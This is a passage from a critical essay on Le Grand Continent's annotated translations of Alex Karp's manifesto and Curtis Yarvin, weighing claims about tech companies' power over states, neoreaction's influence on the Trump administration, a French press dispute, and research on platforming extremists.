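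This makes his position more moderate than the warlord image suggests. If Beijing could bring its technology companies under control in a few months, owning infrastructure doesn't by itself make a company sovereign, and the weakness he describes in Europe is partly a choice. He slightly overstates that weakness, since the European Commission did fine X in December 2025.

Companies have also looked like states before. The Ideas Letter's *Digital Bandung* recalls Firestone's "empire of rubber" in Liberia and the all-powerful "megacorps" of cyberpunk fiction, which grew out of an earlier generation's fear of multinationals. Those companies were powerful, but the prediction that they would replace states did not come true.

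### Karp's argument and the search for a hidden one

Karp presents his own case as a defence of the state. The 22 points condense *The Technological Republic*, the book he published with Nicholas Zamiska in February 2025. It opens with an account of how the American government, above all the military, made early Silicon Valley possible, and how the industry then forgot this and put its talent into phone apps and free email. Karp concludes that engineers have a moral debt to the country and an obligation to take part in its defence. He also argues that adversaries will build AI weapons whether or not Americans hold "theatrical" debates about them, and that deterrence in the coming era will rest on AI as it once rested on the atom bomb. He thinks that if a Marine asks for a better rifle, the country should build it, and that the same goes for software, even while the country argues over whether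 to fight abroad.

The history is sound, and a democracy does need some of its best engineers to work on defence. But owing a debt to their country does not oblige engineers to build whatever its defence ministry wants this year. They could also repay it by building things for hospitals or by paying taxes. Miranda and Gressani object that Karp discredits democratic debate on military AI in advance by treating it as a gift to the enemy. The objection is fair when applied to his word "theatrical", but they could have given him more credit for the point about the rifle, which leaves the choice of wars to the public, because a company that wanted the state as its subsidiary would have little reason to concede that choice.

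They answer that the concession is only superficial. Their method works well on the eighteenth point, where Karp complains that the ruthless exposure of public figures' private lives drives talent out of government. Miranda and Gressani contrast this with ImmigrationOS, the software Palantir is building for the American deportation agency ICE, which they say combines passport files, tax data, number-plate readings and phone data. They infer a rule that shields leaders from scrutiny while exposing the people they govern. However, they quote the phrase "near real-time visibility", which in *Wired*'s April 2025 report on the contract referred to people leaving the country voluntarily. They also write that Palantir resells the data to states, whereas Mosley told MPs that the company licenses software and earns nothing from the NHS's data. The contrast still holds after these corrections, and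 readers can judge it for themselves by comparing what Karp wrote with what his company sells.

The method fails on the eleventh point. Karp writes that society has become too eager for its enemies' downfall and too gleeful about it, and that victory over an opponent is a time to pause, not to rejoice. Miranda and Gressani say the passage reaffirms "the absolute necessity" of conflict, and one of their notes begins "call for the murder of enemies". In the same note, they explain that, for Girard, a group reunites at a scapegoat's expense when it rejoices over a beaten enemy. That is a good reason to read Karp as warning against such rejoicing. In the two preceding points, he asks for more forgiveness in public life and less emotional investment in politics, so the "enemies" may well be domestic political opponents.

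No sentence could refute a reading of this kind, because any peaceable sentence can be treated as camouflage. Strauss developed the method for authors who wrote under threat of persecution, and he ruled out reading between the lines wherever that would be less exact than reading the lines themselves. Nobody is persecuting Karp, whose company advertises its software as a weapons system. Miranda and Gressani also remark that the post looks strangely like an AI-generated summary of the book. If it is one, it is unlikely to contain a carefully hidden meaning. Critics can object to the manifesto without finding one. *Supervillain or Cicero?* (2026) attacks it for its ranking of civilisations and its rejection of pluralism, which Karp states openly in the last two points.

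Miranda and Gressani also make a small factual error. Commenting on the sixteenth point, which defends Musk against people who sneer at his grand ambitions, they write that Karp, Thiel and Musk all belong to the "PayPal mafia", the group of early PayPal executives and employees who went on to found or finance other companies. Thiel and Musk do, but Karp never worked at PayPal. He knew Thiel from Stanford's law school and was finishing a doctorate in Frankfurt around the time eBay bought PayPal in 2002. The error makes a business relationship look like membership of a close-knit group.

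### Influence, dependence and sovereignty

A company has influence when officials listen to it. A state depends on a company when it can't currently do some job without that company. Sovereignty is the final say, including the power to ban a product or dismiss its supplier. A company gains sovereignty only where neither the government nor the voters can overrule it. Most of the evidence for the subsidiary thesis shows dependence.

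The most serious example is Maven, the Pentagon's AI targeting system. Google worked on it until its employees protested in 2018, and Palantir then took over. The United States and Israel began their war on Iran on 28 February 2026, seven weeks before the manifesto. In that war, Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). Human analysts could not easily replace a system that works at that speed.

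One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). The Pentagon had still not released its findings by late November, so outsiders can't check whether Palantir is right.

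None of this means that Palantir decided to go to war. The system reportedly also ran Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic. *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (The Next Web, June 2026) reports that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that month that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played at Minab. A supplier that can't find out what its product did is hardly governing. Democracy suffers in a different way, because the army, the software company and the model maker can each blame someone else, which leaves voters with nobody to hold responsible.

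Musk's Department of Government Efficiency, or DOGE, came closer to direct rule by a businessman. Miranda and Gressani link it to Yarvin's old plan to "Retire All Government Employees" and write that it first aimed to halve the federal budget. But the target Musk announced in October 2024 was to cut at least two trillion dollars, a little under a third of the budget. By April 2025 he predicted savings of 150 billion. DOGE later claimed more than 200 billion, but its published lists contained gross errors, including an 8 million dollar contract entered as 8 billion. Total federal spending rose that year.

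DOGE failed by its own measure, but it did a great deal of damage to the civil service. More than 300,000 federal employees left in 2025, and the administration dismantled the foreign aid agency USAID without Congress voting to abolish it. Musk, an unelected company owner, had a large part in both, which goes beyond ordinary influence. But the president had given him that power and could take it back. Musk left at the end of May 2025, as his temporary appointment was running out, and within days he quarrelled with Trump over the budget bill. In November the head of the government's personnel office told Reuters that DOGE no longer existed as a central body.

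The quarrel also showed how much the government depends on SpaceX. Trump threatened to cancel the government's contracts with Musk's companies. Musk replied that SpaceX would retire its Dragon capsule, then the only American spacecraft carrying NASA's crews to the space station. He withdrew the threat within hours. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in July that officials had reviewed SpaceX's contracts and found most of them too important to cancel.

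A year later the government showed that it could overrule a leading AI company. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic could not restore until 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. A presidential order that month had described early government access to new models as voluntary and said it imposed no licensing requirement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

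This episode is hard to reconcile with the idea that the state has become a subsidiary. It fits techno-Caesarism better, since the executive improvised in using its powers and the company gave way. The first idea could still hold for Palantir, because forbidding a company to sell a product is much easier than doing without one the army uses every day.

European governments are in a weaker position than Washington because they depend on many of the same suppliers but can't give them the same orders. Britain's Science, Innovation and Technology Committee warned in *MPs warn that Palantir’s increasing presence in the UK public sector* (2026) that plans for digital public services could end up "at the mercy" of foreign actors. Since June 2026, those actors include the American government as well as the companies. A hospital or ministry abroad that builds its work on an American model could lose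 access to that model through a decision in Washington, even if the company opposes the decision.

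## The dispute over the ideas' influence and over publishing them

A decision in Washington can cut off a foreign hospital's software, so it matters where the people who make such decisions get their ideas. Miranda thinks neoreaction is a major source. According to Boussac's summary of his book, Miranda calls the movement the ideological matrix of Trump's second term and traces the people, organisations and money that connect its writers to the administration. According to Annahar, he thinks Vance's rise did much to turn marginal ideas into the "ideological laboratory" of Trumpism. He also argues that the investors see innovation as a form of salvation that the old democratic order obstructs, and rejects the view that they are mere opportunists.

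Miranda admits that the monarchist coup never came, and says the movement's success lies in helping to "restructure the political space" of democracies. That is a much weaker claim than the word "matrix" implies, and it would be true of many movements that never supplied a government's programme.

### Influence or resemblance?

The best evidence for Miranda's view concerns Vance. Durand Folco notes that Thiel has backed Vance since 2015, and that Vance said in a 2024 interview that Yarvin had greatly influenced his thinking. On a podcast in 2021, Vance had already named Yarvin and advised Trump to fire every mid-level bureaucrat and "replace them with our people". The future vice-president named his source in the same conversation as he made a proposal very similar to Yarvin's, so the link is more than a resemblance.

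It is harder to link that podcast to what the government did in 2025. Musk ran the cuts, but other people wrote the plan to remove civil servants. Trump signed an order in October 2020 that would have made many policy officials easier to dismiss. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, then planned a wider overhaul in Project 2025. Durand Folco says that Project 2025 repeats most of Yarvin's "butterfly revolution", a 2022 plan to privatise the government and give the executive total authority. But lawyers in Ronald Reagan's Justice Department argued in the 1980s that the president should control the whole executive branch, so Yarvin and Heritage could both have drawn on an older tradition. Durand Folco acknowledges that his article involved no fieldwork or precise empirical inquiry.

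Other supposed signs of influence are weaker. According to the European Review of Books' notice of his book, Miranda traces three shocks of early 2025 to these ideologies: Vance's speech in Munich, Musk's chainsaw and Trump's plan for a Riviera in Gaza. But the chainsaw was a gift from Argentina's president, Javier Milei, whom Miranda himself does not class as a neoreactionary. And Trump's son-in-law Jared Kushner, a property developer, had praised the value of Gaza's waterfront about a year before Trump announced the plan.

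Durand Folco's example of Starbase has the same problem. In May 2025 the residents of SpaceX's launch site in Texas, most of them company employees, voted to make it a town. He sees it as one of the "patches" in Yarvin's scheme, small states run by firms that would compete for residents. But Starbase is a municipality under Texas law, and American companies were already building towns for their workers in the nineteenth century.

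To show that Yarvin influenced a decision, a historian would want evidence that an official had read him before making it, and a draft or message containing his idea. The decision should also include something the official could not easily have found elsewhere. A wish to shrink the government does not meet this last condition, since Republicans have had it for decades. A board of shareholders with the power to dismiss the president would meet it, but the administration has proposed nothing like that.

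Boussac's main objection is that Miranda studies how neoreactionaries produced their ideas and says little about who received them. She points to Lisa McGirr's *Suburban Warriors*, a history of American conservatism, which found that conservative ideas changed politics once they had become part of people's daily lives, first locally and then nationally. Boussac sees no sign yet that neoreaction has become part of daily life in this way outside the internet.

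This standard suits a mass movement better than one that aims to convert elites, because a few dozen readers could matter a great deal if one of them is the vice-president. Researchers therefore most need to study how officials, congressional staff and investors have received the ideas, which would take interviews and archives rather than a survey of voters.

Boussac's doubts about coherence are harder to answer. Miranda concedes that perhaps only Trump can hold the factions of the American far right together. Boussac adds that American conservatives have built such coalitions before. In the 1950s William F. Buckley and Frank Meyer, writers at the magazine *National Review*, tried to fuse anti-communists, libertarians and traditionalists into an electoral majority. Such a coalition has several sources, and Durand Folco himself pairs neoreaction with paleoconservatism, the older nationalist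 current that favours tariffs and opposes foreign wars. Trump was calling for tariffs in the 1980s, long before Yarvin started blogging.

She is also right to question Miranda's sequence, in which George W. Bush's neoconservatism gives way to the alt-right and the alt-right to neoreaction. Yarvin was already blogging while Bush was president, before the alt-right was well known, so the sequence can describe the order in which the groups became famous but not the order in which their ideas appeared.

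Beauchamp (2026), in *The unbearable emptiness of Curtis Yarvin*, accepts that Yarvin has influenced Vance, Thiel and Musk but denies that he has anything to teach them. After the Republicans lost the midterm elections of November 2026, Yarvin wrote that American parties are armies, and that Republicans should treat their voters as soldiers "amped up on loathing and fear". Beauchamp asks how this differs from what Trump's party already does. The post is also awkward for Miranda, because in it Yarvin complains as an outsider that Republicans misunderstand politics, which he would have little need to do if he had written their programme.

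Yarvin is worth studying because he has clearly influenced some powerful people, but the evidence is too weak to justify the word "matrix". Miranda himself finds that the movement has barely spread in France, where its translators are mostly sympathisers: a blog collective called RAGE Culture and the publishing house of Julien Rochedy, a far-right identitarian. French parties have not taken up the ideas, and Miranda doubts they would last in a political culture with little taste for libertarianism. *Le Grand Continent* is a far more respectable outlet for the same writers than RAGE Culture or Rochedy's publishing house.

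### Bourmeau's attack and the editors' reply

Sylvain Bourmeau, who directs AOC and produces programmes for the public radio station France Culture, has been the most persistent critic of that choice. On 26 May 2025 AOC published a talk on Covid conspiracy theories. In the introduction, AOC asked whether the Yarvin interview was really a way to take apart a conspiracy theory when it gave him a chance to develop it, and added that Le Grand Continent had already given Thiel and Andreessen the floor "without distance or contextualisation".

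The speaker gave the talk at the review's own seminar on 13 May, where the president of France's Covid-19 scientific council and the director of the ENS joined researchers in the humanities and social sciences. The review streamed the seminar live and published a transcript. In their reply, Le Grand Continent's editors say AOC did not mention where the talk took place. If so, AOC left out the best evidence against its charge. But the seminar only partly answers that charge, because many readers of the interview will never have seen the seminar.

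Bourmeau's article of 30 January 2026, which ran to more than 8,500 words, went much further. The editors quote short excerpts that they chose, so his best arguments may be missing here. The article's thesis was "Ils font l'extrême droite", roughly "they are making the far right". He accused the review of softening the texts of "techno-fascists" and of spreading foreign propaganda under cover of "knowing the enemy". He also wrote that it had entrusted the commentary on Thiel to intellectuals from the Italian "neo-fascist nebula".

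The editors' lawyers demanded corrections to 45 passages. Much of the quarrel concerns people and their connections:

- The editors say that the political scientist Gilles Kepel never ran the paper edition, and that Gressani had nothing to do with a start-up called Vestigia.
- They deny any link with the conservative billionaire Pierre-Édouard Stérin, the Italian activist Francesco Giubilei or the Thiel Foundation.
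- They say that Enrico Letta, not Matteo Renzi, founded a school of politics in Rome that the article discusses.
- They defend Andrea Venanzoni, one of the commentators on Thiel, as a legal scholar with a thesis on the "digital state", and point out that Benanti and the Irish sociologist Kieran Keohane commented on Thiel as well.

Outsiders can confirm that Letta founded the school. Benanti's part in the commentary is also hard to reconcile with the claim of sympathy for Thiel, since he later called Thiel a heretic. Denials of private links are harder to verify, but the burden of proof lies with the person who alleges them. The editors' tone weakens their case when they call AOC's conduct a "Trumpist manipulation of reality". They also declined to debate Bourmeau on France Culture, on the grounds that he works there.

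The accuracy of the 45 corrections does not settle whether it is a mistake to print Yarvin at length or whether the translations are useful.

The editors defend publishing these ideas by arguing that the bloggers and entrepreneurs behind them are helping to redefine the politics of the world's strongest power, and that most people want to understand the ideas in order to resist them. They describe their readers as adults who need no guardian. They also observe that Bourmeau's article never gives Donald Trump's full name, as if *Le Grand Continent* had invented the subject. They write that it would be absurd to blame the review for a change of regime in Washington.

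The worry about legitimacy concerns Yarvin's standing in Europe. *Le Monde* raised a similar worry about Yarvin's invitation to speak at a conference on democracy in the Bavarian Alps, warning that it could help his ideas enter European politics. The blog letempsdessalauds makes a related complaint about da Empoli's novel *Le Mage du Kremlin*. The blog is probably the work of Hugues Jallon, whose posts against the review the editors mention. It quotes the researcher Cécile Vaissié, who wrote that repeating ideologues' words without analysis is dangerous because it strengthens Kremlin propaganda. Her complaint applies to a novel, which has no marginal notes. It applies more to the manifestos in the Gallimard volume, which follow one another after a shared introduction, than to a text with commentary on every passage.

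The editors' defence also depends on the answer to Miranda's question, because the case for translating these authors is stronger the more they shape American policy. The review has an interest in a high estimate of their influence, since it co-publishes Miranda's book. When it introduced the interview, Le Grand Continent (2025) treated the success of Yarvin's theories within the administration as a fact and asked him to explain it. Boussac's doubts are a reason to ask whether the theories have succeeded there.

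Even so, a good reason to print the full text rather than a summary is that readers can check the commentary against it. Anyone who doubts that Karp called for the murder of enemies can look at his eleventh point. Rochedy already sells a French edition of Yarvin, so if the review refused to publish the texts, they would still be available in French, but in a version from an admirer.

Beauchamp describes a subtler risk, that writers like Yarvin rely on their readers to interpret them charitably. He reads Yarvin's claim that parties are armies generously, to mean that if the Democrats won in 2028 they would shut Republicans out of power for good, and then shows that Yarvin offers no evidence for this. A commentator who supplies the missing argument, or a distinguished ancestor for it, without checking for evidence makes the text look better than it is.

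### What happens when people hear an extremist interviewed

Neither Bourmeau nor the editors offer evidence of how such texts affect readers. In *The platforming is the point*, Thompson and Sengul examine interviews with Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and the politician Marjorie Taylor Greene, but two case studies can't measure an effect on the audience. Bolet and Foos (2025) measured such an effect in *Media Platforming and the Normalisation of Extreme Right Views*, using real interviews that Sky News broadcast in 2018.

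The Australian experiment used an interview with Blair Cottrell, the former leader of the United Patriots Front, in which the interviewer let his claims pass. The British one used an interview with Tommy Robinson, a founder of the English Defence League, in which the interviewer asked for his sources and objected that stopping the building of mosques violated freedom of worship. The researchers randomly assigned people in representative samples of 5,062 Australians and 5,482 Britons to hear either a weather report or about two minutes of the interview. The British sample had an extra group, so some people heard Robinson with the journalist's challenges and others heard the same claims with the challenges cut out.

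Afterwards everyone said how far they agreed with the activist's statements and what share of the population they thought agreed. The table gives the change in percentage points compared with the people who heard the weather.

| Interview | Own agreement | Estimate of how many others agree |
|---|---|---|
| Australia, unchallenged | +3 to 4 | +2 to 3 |
| Britain, unchallenged | +3 to 5 | +6 |
| Britain, challenged | no change | +2 |

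Critical questioning therefore removed the effect on people's own opinions and cut the effect on their perception of public opinion by about two thirds. The effects were small, but they came from a couple of minutes of audio. Whether the announcer attributed the clip to Sky News or to a YouTube channel made no clear difference. In the University of Essex's *Platforming right-wing views helps normalise them* (2025), Bolet calls the result "very sobering" for anyone who thinks that broadcasting such views discredits them.

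Two further findings bear on how *Le Grand Continent* marks its texts. Hearing Robinson, with or without challenges, raised the share of listeners who identified him as a far-right figure by about 60 points. The unchallenged interview also damaged his reputation, since 60 per cent of those who heard it did not find him respectable, against about 45 per cent in the weather group. Yet the same people moved towards his statements. A sepia page or a distorted portrait shows readers what sort of author they are dealing with, but Bolet and Foos's listeners already knew this about Robinson, and he still persuaded them unless somebody answered his claims.

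Hardly anyone knew Cottrell, which makes his case closer to Yarvin's in France. In the weather group, 87 per cent had no view on whether he was respectable. Among those who heard the unchallenged interview, about half found him respectable and about a third did not. A first appearance can win an obscure figure admirers it would not win a notorious one.

There are good reasons to doubt that Bolet and Foos's numbers apply to an annotated translation. Their participants did not choose to listen, whereas the review's subscribers seek out long, difficult texts, often to argue with them. The statements concerned immigration and crime, on which many people already partly agreed with the activists, while few French readers already lean towards monarchy. For ethical reasons, Bolet and Foos also corrected the false claims as soon as participants had answered, so nobody knows how long the effects would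 have lasted.

Educated liberals are not necessarily immune, though. The unchallenged interviews did not push listeners with liberal attitudes away from the statements, and any difference between them and more authoritarian listeners was too small to be statistically reliable. The effect was about the same size in Australia, where initial agreement was high, as in Britain, where it was much lower.

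A translation with a factual reply beside each claim, as in the better notes on Palantir, is the nearest equivalent to an interview in which the journalist challenges the speaker. The first part of the Yarvin interview, which left his 75-year cycle unchallenged, is closer to the version without the journalist's questions. The corrections should have appeared next to his answers, because corrections at a seminar weeks later come too late for most readers.

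Good notes may not prevent the smaller effect, in which readers overestimate how many people agree. The risk is probably greater at *Le Grand Continent* than it was at Sky News, because its editors tell readers outright that these authors matter. A reader could finish a thoroughly critical commentary with no sympathy for Yarvin and still greatly overestimate how many people in Washington share his views. The review could test this by giving some subscribers the annotated text and others a short summary, then asking both groups how many of Trump's officials they think want a monarch.
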